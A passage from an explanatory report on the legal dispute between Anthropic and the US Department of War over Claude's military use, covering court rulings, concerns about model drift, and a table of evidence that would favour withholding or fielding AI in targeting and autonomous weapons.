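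Michael had also warned in a memo that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The California court found no evidence for this. A deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot alter it remotely, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers. This is a good answer to the fear of tampering, but it does not settle whether distribution shift is a problem, because a fixed model can still perform worse when its inputs differ from its training data.

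The California court ruled in August that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful, and the appeals court upheld the company's exclusion under a different statute in September. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A department spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department has stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

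### Where the two sides differ

Supporters and opponents of faster fielding can agree that field data will differ from test data and that a mistaken strike is a grave harm. They disagree about how much evidence is enough, whether people will catch a system's errors, and how harmful it is to wait. Each disagreement is partly about facts that research could establish.

| Question | Result that would favour withholding | Result that would favour fielding |
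|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence cover the expected conditions? | High or widely varying error on independent images from those conditions | Low error on several hundred images from each condition, with rare targets counted separately |
| How does the system compare with people? | Analysts do clearly better on the same unfamiliar images | The system does as well or better, and its errors are not all of one kind |
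| Do people catch its errors? | Crews accept many errors that testers have planted, at the pace of a real mission | Crews reject nearly all of them at that pace |
| What does waiting cost? | Network approval or staffing takes longer than the tests | Dated records show that useful systems stood idle only because of tests |
| Does the force learn from use? | Labels or data rights are missing, so fielded versions hardly improve | Errors in the field fall measurably from one version to the next, and silent running could not have achieved this |

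For fully autonomous weapons, the first three results would bear directly on Amodei's objection that today's models are not reliable enough. Good results should weaken that objection, although he also asks for oversight that he says does not yet exist. Michael objects to a vendor controlling lawful uses. Bad results would not change his mind about that, but they could lead the department to impose the same limit itself.
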